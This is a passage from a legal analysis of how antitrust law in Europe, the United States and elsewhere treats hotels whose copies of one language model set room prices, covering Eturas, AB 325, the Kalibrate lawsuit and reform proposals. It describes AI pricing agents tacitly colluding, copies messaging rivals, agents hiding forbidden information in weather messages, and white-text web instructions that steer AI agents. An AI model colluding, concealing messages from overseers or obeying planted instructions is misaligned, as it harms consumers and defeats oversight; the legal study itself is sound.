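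| It knew and did nothing | The court may presume that it took part |
| It knew, and clearly objected to Eturas or reported the cap to the authorities | The agency has rebutted the presumption |
| It knew, but systematically gave discounts above 3 percent | The agency can rebut the presumption |
| Nobody can show that it knew, but the software capped its discounts | It is not liable, unless other evidence shows that it tacitly agreed |

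Normally a firm has to distance itself in front of the other participants. Here it could be enough for an agency to tell Eturas that it objected, because no agency knew which of its competitors had received the message.

The Court required awareness of the message before a court could presume participation, and it held that the presumption of innocence prevents a court from inferring awareness from the sending alone. Some accounts make the ruling sound harsher, such as Wiggers (2026), who writes in *Europe Steps Up Antitrust Enforcement Against Algorithmic Pricing* that sending the message and applying the cap were enough to presume participation. The Lithuanian court applied the ruling to the facts later in 2016, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017).

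The Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules, had reasoned much as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Interstate Circuit*. As Mondaq summarizes the opinion, each agency knew that the others had received the notice and could infer that they would comply. The main difference is the burden of proof. An American jury may infer an agreement from silence followed by compliance, but the plaintiff has to persuade it to do so, whereas in Europe an agency that knew of the notice and kept quiet has to explain itself.

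### Outside contractors and shared software

In *VM Remonts* (2016), three companies had bid to supply food to schools in a Latvian town. The same outside contractor worked on all three bids and used one company's prices to calculate the other two. The Court held that a company is automatically liable for what its employees do, but is liable for what an independent contractor does only in three situations. The first is if the contractor in reality works under the company's direction or control. The second is if the company knows what its competitors and the contractor are trying to achieve and intends to contribute. The third is if the company could reasonably foresee their conduct and accepted the risk.

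The contractor can be liable too. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organized meetings for cartels in plastics additives but sold no additives itself. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court upheld its fines because Article 101 is not limited to firms that compete in the affected market. A software vendor therefore can't avoid liability just because it doesn't sell hotel rooms itself.

The Commission's guidelines apply these judgments to algorithms. Firms may use software to monitor competitors' prices and may feed it public data. If competitors use software to agree on prices, the Commission calls this "collusion by code" and typically treats it as a cartel, whatever the market conditions. Wiggers describes a simple example from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) in 2016. Two online sellers of posters agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and programmed their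 repricing software accordingly. One reported the cartel and escaped a fine, and the other paid £163,371.

In the Commission's view, a firm can infringe Article 101 without any such agreement. Combining competitors' sensitive data in one company's pricing tool "could amount to horizontal collusion". The same applies to entering a pricing rule in a shared tool, such as an instruction to charge 5 percent less than a particular competitor. This second example makes most sense if competitors can see the rule or the tool can use it when setting their prices, because a hotel that gives the same instruction privately to its own copy reveals nothing to competitors. The guidelines set out the Commission's approach and do not bind the Court of Justice.

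### Variant A: separate copies and public prices

The result in variant A is the same as in the United States. The hotels have had no contact, directly or through the vendor, and each copy adapts to rates that anyone can look up. An authority that relied on the parallel $205 prices would lose under *Wood Pulp II*.

Enforcers accept this limit. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes algorithms that follow a price leader and punish price cuts without any human communication. The CMA says the UK prohibition, which closely follows Article 101, applies only "to the extent the conduct amounts to an agreement or concerted practice". It says it could also deal with such a market through a market investigation, which doesn't depend on finding an infringement.

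*Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), a background note by the OECD secretariat, calls tacit coordination by generative AI hypothetical so far. It describes the problem as one of evidence, particularly of intent and foreseeability. That seems too optimistic for variant A. An investigator could have every log and email and still find no contact between the hotels, so better evidence would only confirm that they had acted separately.

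### Variant B: choosing the model because rivals use it

The outcome of variant B is the hardest to predict. The OECD secretariat writes that rivals using a common vendor or platform that facilitates collusion may be engaged in a concerted practice if they know, or should know, that "shared algorithms align their behaviour". It reports that Japan's competition authority takes a similar view, that firms that never communicate may still break Japanese law if they share an understanding that their common algorithm will coordinate prices. The manager in variant B seems to fit both descriptions.

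But awareness isn't enough without contact between competitors. In *Eturas*, awareness mattered because competitors had been sent a message proposing a common restriction. The manager in variant B received no such proposal, and no hotel has revealed its plans to another. The Court of Justice also held that a technical restriction in shared software does not by itself show that its users took part in a concerted practice. A European court would therefore probably find no infringement, though with less confidence than an American one, because "indirect contact" is a broad term and the Court hasn't ruled on a case like this.

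The two systems would treat the hotels differently if the facts changed slightly. Suppose the vendor of a hotel pricing product writes to all four hotels that, from Monday, its software will stop recommending prices below those of other subscribers, so that everyone's margins recover. The managers read the message, say nothing and keep using the software. This is very close to *Eturas*, and each hotel would have to show that it had objected, reported the message or regularly charged less than the software recommended. In the United States, the guests would have to prove that the hotels' silence meant acceptance.

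Release notes for a general-purpose model would be much weaker evidence. A developer might tell millions of customers that the new version is less likely to start price wars, but a hotel that read the notes would not know whether its three rivals used the model or had read them too.

### Variant C: messages between the copies

Variant C is the easiest case for a European authority. It could call the holiday weekend exchange an agreement or a concerted practice, and may not need to choose. Discussing future prices is a *restriction by object*, the European counterpart of conduct that is illegal per se, so the authority would not have to prove that guests paid more.

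European and American law differ more when one copy announces that it will charge $225 next week and the other copies never reply. An American court would treat the announcement as only an invitation to collude, which Section 1 does not cover. The European guidelines treat a disclosure by a single firm as a possible concerted practice, whether it comes by telephone, chat message or input to a shared algorithmic tool. European law presumes that a hotel that receives the information and stays in business will use it, unless the hotel distances itself from the disclosure or reports it.

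The hotels would argue that no person had read the messages. In *Eturas*, an agency could avoid liability by showing that it had never opened the message. Here a copy did open it, and the Court has not decided whether that makes the hotel aware of its contents. It should if a copy is comparable to an employee. The Commission's guidelines make that comparison, stating that an algorithm "remains under the firm's control" just as an employee or a closely supervised consultant does.

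A hotel that rents a finished pricing agent from a vendor might prefer to compare the agent to an independent contractor. Under *VM Remonts*, one sign that a firm controls its contractor is that the contractor has little freedom in how it does the work. Software that hotels rent because it can work alone doesn't fit that description well. But the hotel would still be liable if it could reasonably have foreseen the agent's messages and accepted the risk. Prompers and colleagues expect enforcers to focus on this question and ask whether the firm had suitable oversight in place. Anthropic's experiment with private channels would make it hard for the hotel to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the messages.

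European law also requires a less culpable state of mind. An American prosecutor must prove more than recklessness to convict, whereas the Commission can fine a firm for a negligent infringement. A hotel whose manager knew that the copy could contact rivals but never checked whether it did is therefore at much greater risk in Europe. The EU itself can't send anyone to prison, but in the UK individuals can also face criminal conviction.

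Hidden messages count as contact too. The CMA cites an experiment in which AI agents, told not to share sensitive information, learned to hide it in a message about the weather. Prompers and colleagues describe a cruder method, in which a firm puts white text on a white web page to instruct any AI agent that reads it. If the four hotels agreed to do this to one another, they would be colluding. If only one hotel did it, and its rivals' copies raised prices without their managers' knowledge, that hotel would have tried to influence its rivals' conduct, but the rivals might be closer to victims than participants.

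A hotel that finds the messages should tell the other three hotels that it rejects the arrangement, or go to the authorities. Closing the channel is not enough, because distancing under the guidelines depends on what the other participants understand, and hotels whose messages go unanswered may assume that the arrangement still stands.

The hotel might also use a replay in its defence. If the copies still charge $205 with the messages blocked, the hotel could argue that the messages had no influence on its price, and so rebut the presumption from *Anic*. The argument is new and might defeat a charge of concerted practice, which requires a causal link between the messages and the price. It wouldn't help if the authority charged the hotels with an agreement instead, because an agreement to fix prices infringes Article 101 even if nobody carries it out.

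Liability would probably cost less than in the United States. The maximum fine is 10 percent of a firm's annual turnover. At $205, one of the four hotels takes in about $14.3 million a year, so its fine could not exceed about $1.4 million. That is less than the $4.4 million or so that charging $205 instead of $133 adds to its profit every year. The limit applies to the turnover of the whole business, so a hotel owned by a large chain could face a far larger fine than an independent one. Guests can also claim compensation, but it normally covers only what they lost, not three times that amount as in the United States.

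### Variant D: the vendor's pool of confidential data

An American court has to find a rim before it can treat variant D as price fixing, while a European authority can concentrate on the data. If the hotels knew that the vendor was using each hotel's planned discounts to advise the others, they exchanged information about future prices through a third party. The Commission regards this kind of exchange as particularly likely to lead to collusion, and the Court has treated such exchanges as restrictions by object. Nobody has to prove that the hotels promised to follow the recommendations, although Hovenkamp considers such a promise decisive in American law.

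The CMA is already investigating real hotels on this basis. In February 2026 it opened a case against Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar, which owns an analytics tool called STR. CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026) describes the suspected conduct as sharing sensitive information through a data provider, and does not mention recommended prices. When it announced the case, the CMA explained that such sharing makes rivals less uncertain about one another, so they can coordinate more easily. It had not yet decided whether anyone had broken the law. Wiggers reports that Poland's authority is looking at banks and drug wholesalers over similar uses of shared data.

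Managers who often overrode the software would have a weaker defence in Europe than in the United States. A European court would presume that they had used the pooled information, even if only to decide how far to depart from the recommendation. The *Eturas* agencies could rebut the presumption by systematically exceeding the cap, but a hotel that sometimes charged $190 when the software recommended $205 would not be departing from the recommendations systematically.

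If the hotels did not know about the pool, the rule from *VM Remonts* applies. A hotel is not liable if the vendor shared its data without telling it and the hotel could not reasonably have foreseen this. But it may be liable if it could have foreseen the sharing and accepted the risk, which is easier to prove than actual knowledge. A clause about pooled data on page 30 of the contract could be enough, even if the manager never read it. The CMA warns businesses that they may be breaking the law if they can reasonably expect a recommendation to draw on a competitor's confidential data, even if nobody has told them.

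Replacing individual figures with averages would give the hotels only limited protection. Suppose the vendor reports only the average rate that the four hotels charged, including private discounts. If one hotel secretly cuts its price from $205 to $161, the average falls to $194, and the other three know that someone has cut its price. The Commission makes the same point in its guidelines about markets with very few firms, where it may be enough to learn that "someone" has deviated. Older data is safer. In past cases, the Commission has treated company data more than a year old as historical, which is close to the 12-month limit in RealPage's American settlement. However, it judges the age of data by how often firms in the market reprice.

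The vendor would be liable alongside the hotels if it meant to contribute to what they were doing and either knew about it or could have foreseen it. The first of them to report could ask for leniency. The CMA recently extended its leniency policy to cover exchanges of sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

### Collective dominance as a fallback

Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits "one or more undertakings" from abusing a dominant position, so several firms can be dominant together. In *Compagnie Maritime Belge* (2000), the Court of Justice held that they don't need an agreement to be jointly dominant. Economic links between them, which may come from the structure of the market, are enough if they lead the firms to act as a single entity. An authority with no evidence of contact could try to use Article 102 against the hotels in variants A and B.

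A finding of collective dominance would have to meet three conditions, which the EU's lower court set out in a merger case, *Airtours v Commission* (2002), and later applied to Article 102. Each firm must be able to see what the others are doing. The firms must have reason to fear retaliation if they depart from the common policy. Customers and outside competitors must be unable to defeat that policy.

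Public room rates satisfy the first condition. The second could fail if replays showed that the hotels' copies ignored most price cuts, as Lee's Claude and Gemini agents did once prices had settled. The hotels could then argue that they faced no retaliation for undercutting one another and were therefore not collectively dominant, even though their guests would still be paying $205. The third depends on how many guests would switch to holiday apartments or the next town.

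Even if the authority met all three conditions, it would still have to prove an abuse, because dominance itself is lawful. The hotels in variant A have done nothing except charge a high price. Article 102 covers unfair prices, and *United Brands* (1978) gives a test. The authority asks whether the margin over cost is excessive and, if so, whether the price is unfair in itself or compared with competing products. The hotels charge $205 for a room that costs them $100, so the margin is arguably excessive. It is harder to show that the price is unfair compared with competing products, because every competing hotel in town charges the same.

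The authority could instead compare the hotels' prices with those in similar towns, since the Court has accepted comparisons between places if the difference in price is significant and persistent. But hotels in those towns may also charge $205 if they use copies of the same model. An authority that won its case would also have to decide what the hotels may charge, which is the same difficulty Turner saw in American law.

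## Other laws that reach shared pricing tools

An American court could not punish variant A because it involves no agreement, and a European court could not because it involves no contact between rivals. A case against variant B would probably fail for the same reasons. An enforcer who still wants to bring the price down from $205 needs a law that requires different proof. California has a statute on shared pricing algorithms, New York has one on rent-setting software, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against some conduct by a single firm. The British and German competition authorities can change how a market works without accusing anyone of an infringement.

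### What California's AB 325 covers

California's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act of 1907, broadly resembles the Sherman Act. AB 325 amended it, effective January 1, 2026. Most similar laws cover only rents, but AB 325 applies to every industry.

The amendment concerns the "common pricing algorithm". *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter to petrol companies from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, quotes the definition. The term covers "any methodology, including a computer, software, or other technology" that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to set, recommend, align, stabilize or otherwise influence prices or other commercial terms. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the definition does not distinguish between public and private data, and that "price" includes pay, so software that recommends wages could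 also qualify.

The four copies in variant A seem to fit most of the definition, since a language model is software, four hotels use it, and it turns rivals' public rates into a recommended price. It is less clear that they meet the requirement of one methodology that is both shared and supplied with competitor data. The hotels share the trained model, which doesn't contain tonight's room rates. Each copy gets those rates through instructions and data feeds that its hotel set up for itself.

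The hotels would argue that "methodology" means the whole set-up, and that each hotel has its own. The guests would answer that the model is the methodology, because it converts rates into a price. The guests' reading is closer to the text, but legislators said they wanted something closer to the hotels' reading. According to an official analysis quoted by Paul, Weiss, the law would not affect businesses that develop or use "their own proprietary pricing tools".

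An earlier draft covered tools that processed "the same or substantially similar data" for a similar purpose. Business groups objected that this would cover separate algorithms, since most pricing software learns from the same kinds of data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that draft, *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), replied that the bill dealt only with a single algorithm advising several users. The legislature later replaced the wording but didn't define when separately running copies count as a single algorithm. If all four hotels bought one finished product with a built-in feed of local rates, they would find it much harder to argue that each had its own methodology.

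Read literally, the definition covers a rule in a trade manual, such as "charge 2 percent less than your nearest competitor", once two shops follow it. The definition is too broad to separate harmful tools from harmless ones, so the law's reach depends on its two bans.

### Agreement and coercion

The first prohibition in California Business and Professions Code *§ 16729* (2025) bans using or distributing such an algorithm to carry out an agreement that restrains trade (a "contract, combination in the form of a trust, or conspiracy"). Variant A lacks this element. Each hotel has a contract with the vendor, but a subscription that leaves the hotel free to set its own rates does not obviously restrain trade, as the Ninth Circuit held under federal law in the Las Vegas case. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* concludes that AB 325 may add nothing to what the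 Cartwright Act already prohibited.

The guests could argue from the Cartwright Act's definition of a trust, which is "a combination of capital, skill, or acts by two or more persons" for purposes that include raising prices. Four hotels that all rely on the same model might be said to combine their acts. But the Senate committee, citing the California Supreme Court, says a complaint must allege, among other things, the formation and operation of a conspiracy, so Variant B has the same gap as under Section 1. The June 2025 draft would have come closer to covering Variant B, because it applied to a user who "knows or should know" that it is taking part in a scheme to fix prices. The final law omits that test.

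The other ban prohibits anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing another person to adopt a price that it recommends, even if rivals haven't agreed on anything. The statute doesn't define coercion, but the Senate committee described it as imposing negative consequences for refusing the price, such as charging a penalty, withholding a financial benefit or hiding a seller's listings. Opponents complained that coercion is not an antitrust concept, but the committee cited a 1982 California decision under which a supplier's coercion of its distributors could create an unlawful combination.

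Suppose the vendor in variant D charges a hotel an extra $500 a month if its managers reject more than a tenth of the recommended prices. On a night with 1,000 potential guests, a hotel gains about $15,400 by cutting its price from $205 to $161 while the others hold theirs, so the fee would not stop a manager who wanted to cut. It would still be a penalty for rejecting the recommended price, and the committee's description does not require a large penalty. Paul, Weiss thinks the ban might also reach vendors that give industry data only to customers who contribute their own.

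*California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), from the office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Aguiar-Curry, describes liability as applying "only when a business is forced to follow a common pricing algorithm". That is accurate for the coercion ban but not for the ban on agreements. A hotel that willingly joined a price-fixing scheme could not defend itself by saying that nobody had forced it.

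### An easier start for plaintiffs

The most useful part of AB 325 for variant B may be a pleading rule that applies to every Cartwright Act conspiracy case, whether or not it involves software. A complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, but it need not allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". The Senate committee wanted to stop California judges from demanding the plus factors that federal courts look for after *Twombly*. California judges also read complaints generously and accept reasonable inferences from the facts alleged.

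Making a lawsuit easier to start gives guests in variant B a better chance of obtaining the managers' emails, which they need to show why the hotels chose the model. Guests in variant A would get the same advantage because their complaint would look identical, so hotels that had done nothing unlawful could face an expensive search of their records before winning.

It is uncertain how much easier the California rule will make it to start a lawsuit. The federal standard already uses the word "plausible", and federal courts apply the test about excluding independent action mainly later, when they decide whether a case should go to trial. A judge could still find that four matching prices and a shared model don't make an agreement plausible. The law firm Paul, Weiss also expects disputes over whether the California rule applies when a defendant moves a case to federal court.

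A companion law, SB 763, raised the maximum criminal fine for a corporation from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater, according to Paul, Weiss. A hotel that earned an extra $4.4 million in a year by charging $205 could face a fine of about $8.7 million, roughly six times the European maximum calculated earlier for an independent hotel. State prosecutors can also seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and injured customers can claim treble damages.

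### The Kalibrate lawsuit

ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* describes one of the first cases to invoke AB 325. On June 22, 2026, three California drivers sued the pricing company Kalibrate and fuel retailers including Marathon, BP, Circle K, 7-Eleven, Walmart and Albertsons. The retailers operate more than 1,700 stations, about a tenth of the state's total, according to Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped drive up California gas prices* (2026). The drivers want to represent everyone who has bought petrol at the retailers' Kalibrate-priced stations since June 2022. They make no claim under the Sherman Act.

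In the complaint *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc*, the drivers' lawyer, Economides, alleges that the software connects directly to pumps and price signs and that retailers leave as much as 90 percent of their pricing decisions to it. Kalibrate's marketing allegedly urged stations to avoid a "race to the bottom" and warned that a price cut could start a "downward spiral" for everyone in the market. The software's screen also gives retailers options to "initiate" or "follow" a *restoration*, which is a large price increase by nearly all the stations in an area at about the same time.

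The complaint in Economides alleges that each retailer made an unlawful agreement with Kalibrate when it handed over its data and pricing. It also alleges that the retailers combined with one another, because each used the software knowing that its competitors did too. The main antitrust claim does not rely on clauses about coercion, although the complaint alleges that some brands control whether their franchisees adopt the software.

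The restoration option is weaker evidence than it seems. A station may lawfully raise its prices after seeing its rivals raise theirs, and automating this with a button doesn't change what the station has done. The option would be much stronger evidence if pressing "initiate" alerted other customers before prices changed, or if Kalibrate's software then recommended the same increase to them. One Kalibrate brochure gives an example of a station that sells 2.2 percent less fuel and earns $587 more a week. Economides calls this stark evidence of harm to competition, but a station that had been charging too little would get the same result by raising its prices, with no help from its rivals.

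The alleged overcharge is about 6 cents a gallon on average and up to 30 cents where many stations have adopted the software. These figures are extrapolated from the German petrol station study that Harrington and others also rely on, not measured in California. The most direct local evidence in the complaint is that prices rose by 3 to 4 cents at one Albertsons site after it adopted the software. If the retailers sell a tenth of the 13.4 billion gallons that Californians buy each year, 6 cents a gallon comes to about $80 million a year before damages are trebled.

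The retailers' obvious reply is that they control too few stations to keep prices high on their own. In the localities that the complaint lists, they control between about 26 and 41 percent of stations. In Victorville, for example, they control 17 of 52. The other stations could undercut a group that raised its prices, so the drivers will have to explain why those stations did not take its customers. Economides argues that the other stations raised their prices too, which is possible but harder to prove.

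### Are separate instances one algorithm?

Kalibrate denies that its software pools customers' data. Its undated product page *AI fuel price optimization* describes each retailer's instance as "entirely separate", trained only on that retailer's data, and says the retailer can reject any price. Kalibrate's *Fuel pricing AI* adds that competing retailers will get different prices because each has its own models and rules. Economides responds that Kalibrate has also advertised "complete visibility on your competitors" and data from more than 6,000 sources, and has allegedly shown potential customers competing stations' confidential sales volumes.

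If the drivers prove that the data was pooled, the case will resemble variant D, and the court may not need to decide whether separate instances form one common pricing algorithm. If Kalibrate's description is right, that question becomes central. A ruling that separately trained instances of one product are a common algorithm would make it very hard for the four hotels to argue that their copies are not, because those copies share the same training. But a ruling for Kalibrate would not automatically protect the hotels, because Kalibrate's instances differ in what they have learned, while the hotels' copies differ only in their instructions and the data they receive.

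Even then, the drivers would have to prove an agreement. Without pooled data, they would need to rely heavily on the marketing, arguing that it was an invitation each retailer knew its rivals had received and accepted. The hotels in variant B have done less than that, since nobody has invited them to do anything.

The drivers also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful ones. Economides argues that "unfair" covers conduct that threatens an antitrust violation or goes against the spirit of antitrust law, so a claim might not require a completed agreement. However, a California appeals court limited such claims in *Chavez v. Whirlpool* (2001), holding that if conduct is not an unreasonable restraint of trade, customers cannot challenge it as unfair on the same grounds.

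As of the summer of 2026, the defendants in the case had not yet filed their responses in court, according to Inc. Kalibrate's legal director told McGlinchy (2026), in *Gas giants use AI to raise prices, lawsuit says*, that the company disagreed with the allegations and would defend itself vigorously. Because the drivers sued in federal court, the judge may first have to decide whether California's easier pleading rule applies there. Canada's Competition Bureau (2024) has been investigating Kalibrate separately. It had reached no conclusion of wrongdoing when it obtained a court order for the company's records in July 2024.

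### Rent-setting software in New York and elsewhere

New York's law took effect in December 2025. Unlike California's, it covers only residential property (Smith, *AB 325 and SB 763*), so it doesn't apply to hotels. But it shows what a legislature can do about cases where there is no agreement.

The law targets software that performs a "coordinating function", which means collecting prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processing them, and recommending rents or other terms. A landlord breaks the law by setting rents based on those recommendations, knowingly or with reckless disregard. Tenants don't have to prove that the landlords promised one another anything. A vendor breaks the law by knowingly or recklessly helping landlords avoid competing, including by licensing them such software.

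If the four hotels were apartment buildings, variant D would be a straightforward case. A manager who suspected that the vendor was pooling data and chose not to ask could be reckless, though recklessness isn't enough for a criminal conviction under the Sherman Act. Variant A is less clear. The law also covers public data, but a copy that reads advertised rents on a public website may not be collecting them "from" landlords, and it recommends a rent to only one landlord.

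RealPage challenged New York's law in federal court in November 2025. It argued that a recommended rent is speech, and that the First Amendment does not allow the state to ban advice based on lawfully obtained public information. The state can answer that it is regulating how landlords set prices, which is commercial conduct. RealPage's argument is weaker against AB 325, because that law's main ban applies only when the software is part of an unlawful agreement, and speech that carries out such an agreement has little constitutional protection.

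Other laws are narrower. Connecticut's law, in force since January 2026, covers rent-setting software that analyses competitors' non-public data. San Francisco has a similar ordinance. Colorado's governor vetoed a rent-setting bill in 2025. States have also sued under their older laws. Skadden's *Weighing the Cost* (2026) lists separate algorithmic pricing cases brought by the attorneys general of Arizona, the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington.

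### Section 5 of the FTC Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair methods of competition". Only the FTC can enforce it, and the Supreme Court has held that it covers some conduct that the Sherman Act does not.

Section 5 of the FTC Act applies most clearly here to an invitation to collude that nobody accepts. In 2010 the FTC accused U-Haul, a truck rental company, of inviting its rival Budget to raise prices, partly through remarks by U-Haul's chief executive on a call with investors. U-Haul settled without admitting a violation. The FTC has settled several such cases, and settlements provide little guidance on how a court would rule. If one hotel's copy in variant C proposed $225 and the others ignored it, the FTC could use the same theory against that hotel, but it would still have to show that the copy's message was the hotel's act.

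If the firms are large enough, the Justice Department can also sue for attempted monopolization under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, even when one firm has not accepted another's proposal to raise prices. Braniff's chairman did not accept such a proposal from American Airlines, but a federal appeals court allowed the case to continue because the two airlines would together have controlled the market if he had. Four hotels that are the only ones in town would together control their market more easily than most firms.

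The FTC has had less success against parallel pricing when no company invited another to collude. In *Boise Cascade v. FTC* (1980), plywood mills in the American South calculated delivery charges as if the wood had come from the Pacific Northwest, which made their prices easier to match. The Ninth Circuit set aside the FTC's order, holding that without an overt agreement, the FTC had to prove the practice had actually fixed or stabilized prices.

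In *E.I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. FTC* (1984), usually known as *Ethyl*, makers of lead additives for petrol had announced price increases well in advance, quoted prices that included delivery, and promised customers that nobody else would get a better price. The FTC argued that these practices made it easier to keep prices uniform. The Second Circuit ruled against the FTC, holding that where there is no agreement, the agency must show some sign of oppressive conduct, such as evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent business reason for the practice. The court noted that Ethyl had adopted some of the practices when it was the only producer and had nobody to coordinate with.

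If an investigator replaces one copy of the model with each of several other models in turn, and the price falls every time, that is evidence that the shared model raised prices. It could satisfy *Boise Cascade* in both variants A and B. *Ethyl* is harder to satisfy in variant A, where each hotel wanted only good demand forecasts. In variant B, an email praising the model because "it doesn't start price wars with itself" is evidence of an anticompetitive purpose. Section 5 is therefore the most promising federal law for variant B, if the FTC can obtain the email and persuade a court that choosing a product for this reason is a method of competition. The hotel would point out that it also had a legitimate reason for its choice.

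The FTC set out its broadest view of Section 5 in a November 2022 policy statement, which lists invitations to collude and practices that facilitate tacit coordination among possible violations. The statement doesn't bind courts, which would start from the two earlier defeats. In recent algorithm cases, the FTC has instead joined the Justice Department in filing statements that support private plaintiffs' conspiracy claims. Skadden reports such filings in cases about rental housing, casino hotels and health-care reimbursement. The FTC adviser who spoke in March 2026 considered tools that don't draw on competitors' data low-risk, which suggests little interest in bringing a case like variant A.

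Even a successful FTC case under Section 5 would do little for past guests. The FTC could order the hotels to change how they use the model, but guests can't sue under Section 5 or collect treble damages.

### Changing a market without an infringement

The UK's Enterprise Act 2002 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigate a whole market if it reasonably suspects that a feature of the market, such as its structure or how firms behave in it, harms competition. The investigation normally lasts up to 18 months. If the CMA finds an *adverse effect on competition*, it must decide what to do about it, and it can order firms to change their conduct or sell part of their business. It doesn't have to show an agreement, contact between firms or a guilty state of mind, but it can't fine anyone for the conduct that caused the problem.

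In 2014, the CMA's predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power against something close to tacit collusion. It found that features of the British cement market allowed the three largest producers to coordinate, but it did not find that they had formed a cartel. It decided that the largest producer should sell a cement plant to create a new competitor. It also restricted the letters in which producers announced general price increases, and delayed the publication of recent production and sales data.

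Similar measures might not work on the hotels. For example, the CMA could delay the copies' access to rivals' rates by three months. If retaliation is permanent once it starts, undercutting from $205 would then be profitable only if the hotel's weight *w* on tomorrow's profit were below about 0.994. A hotel that discounts the future only for interest has a *w* above 0.999, so in theory the threat of retaliation would still deter it. In practice, its rivals may not retaliate permanently, or may notice the cut sooner because they lose bookings. The CMA could test possible orders by replaying the market before imposing one, which it couldn't have done with cement producers. It could also require some hotels to use different software, though Lee's results show that the wrong mixture might raise prices.

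Germany has had a comparable power since November 2023, under section 32f of its Competition Act. After studying a sector, the Federal Cartel Office can declare a *significant and continuing disruption of competition* and order remedies, if its other powers seem insufficient. Under the statute, uniform or coordinated conduct can count as such a disruption. The office can require firms to give competitors access to data, change contract terms and, as a last resort for the most powerful firms, sell assets.

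The disruption must affect at least one national market, several individual markets, or more than one market in some common way. Four hotels in one German town would probably fall outside the law. If copies of the same model were keeping room rates high in dozens of towns, the Cartel Office could deal with all the towns together, which would suit a problem caused by one widely used product.

The table compares what each law requires. It doesn't cover whether a court would attribute a copy's conduct to the hotel.

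| Law | Agreement between rivals | Shared data | Knowledge or intent | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 325, ban on agreements | Normally required | The algorithm must use competitor data, which may be public | No separate test in civil cases | Treble damages, court orders, civil penalties and criminal fines |
| California's AB 325, ban on coercion | Not required | The same | Not stated, but someone must coerce another person | The same |
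| New York's rent-setting law | No separate proof needed against landlords | Software must collect data from at least two landlords | Knowledge or reckless disregard | State antitrust remedies |
| FTC Act, Section 5, invitation to collude | Not required | Not required | The invitation itself is the main evidence | Order to stop |
| FTC Act, Section 5, parallel practices | Not required, but courts then want other proof | Not required | Under *Ethyl*, an anticompetitive purpose or no independent business reason | Order to stop |
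| UK market investigation | Not required | Not required | Not required | Changes to conduct or sale of assets, with no fine for past conduct |
| German section 32f | Not required | Not required | Not required | Changes to conduct and, as a last resort, sale of assets |

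## Proposed changes to the law and how they would work

The laws most likely to lower the $205 price in variant A offer no remedy to guests who have already paid it. Some scholars and legislators have proposed going further by widening the meaning of "agreement" or banning certain pricing programs. Others would impose duties on the firms that use the software or the vendors that sell it.

### Widening the meaning of agreement

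Kaplow would have courts judge coordinated pricing by its economic result, not by whether rivals communicated. A court would use evidence about prices, costs and demand to decide whether the firms had jointly raised prices above the competitive level. If they had, it would impose a penalty large enough to deter them. If coordinated pricing were proved, the four hotels would be liable in both variant A and variant B, and the managers' reasons for choosing the model would hardly matter.

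Kaplow's main argument, the paradox of proof, is that the present rule lets firms escape liability where silent coordination is easiest and most harmful. One objection is that courts will misjudge the competitive price, and that a hotel afraid of a mistaken verdict may give up useful software. Kaplow answers that courts already risk such mistakes when they infer secret communication from economic evidence, and that they can demand stronger proof where a mistake would do a lot of harm.

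Language models can set high prices by mistake, a difficulty Kaplow did not have to consider when writing in 2011. In Lee's hotel markets, four copies of GPT charged $262 on average and earned less than they would have by competing. A rule based on prices would make such hotels pay damages for a mistake that had already lost them money, but guests who overpaid would get no compensation under a rule based on profits.

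Sethi keeps the agreement requirement but argues that adopting a collusive algorithm can satisfy it. Sethi says American law permits tacit collusion for two practical reasons. Courts can't reliably tell a coordinated price from an independent response to the same market conditions, and they have no good remedy, since they could only regulate prices or hide them from the public. Sethi argues that neither problem applies to software, because an expert can test a program for a collusive strategy and a judge can order a firm to stop using it without regulating or hiding prices.

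The test depends on the type of program. If programmers wrote the collusive rule, an expert can find it in the code. If the program learned the rule, the expert runs it in a simulated market and checks whether it settles into rewarding rivals' high prices and punishing low ones. If rivals subscribe to a common algorithm, the court applies Harrington's test and asks whether their average price rises with the number of subscribers. A positive result would support finding a tacit agreement even if the algorithm used only public data and no manager intended to collude. The hotels could therefore be liable in both variants.

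Lee's results suggest that neither the simulation nor the adoption test would work reliably on the hotels. The Claude and Gemini agents kept prices high while seldom punishing a price cut, so they might well pass a simulation that looks for punishment. The result of the adoption test would depend on which model the switching hotels had used before. The average market price rises from $156 to $191 when two DeepSeek hotels switch to Claude, so that all four use it, but falls from $208 to $191 when the two switching hotels had used Gemini.

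It may also be unfair for a manager in variant A to face treble damages for choosing a popular product. Sethi replies that shared intent has never been essential to an unlawful agreement, and that a firm loses nothing worthwhile by giving up a collusive algorithm, because it can get the legitimate benefits from another one. That is a good reason to order the hotels to switch, but a weaker reason to make them pay damages for the months before anybody had tested the model.

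### Banning certain pricing programs

In the article on autonomous price-setting agents, Harrington proposes keeping the agreement requirement and also prohibiting collusive pricing algorithms themselves. The law would define the properties that make an algorithm collusive, chiefly that it rewards a rival for keeping prices high and punishes the rival for cutting them. Using an algorithm with those properties would be illegal whatever the firm intended, so variants A and B would again have the same result.

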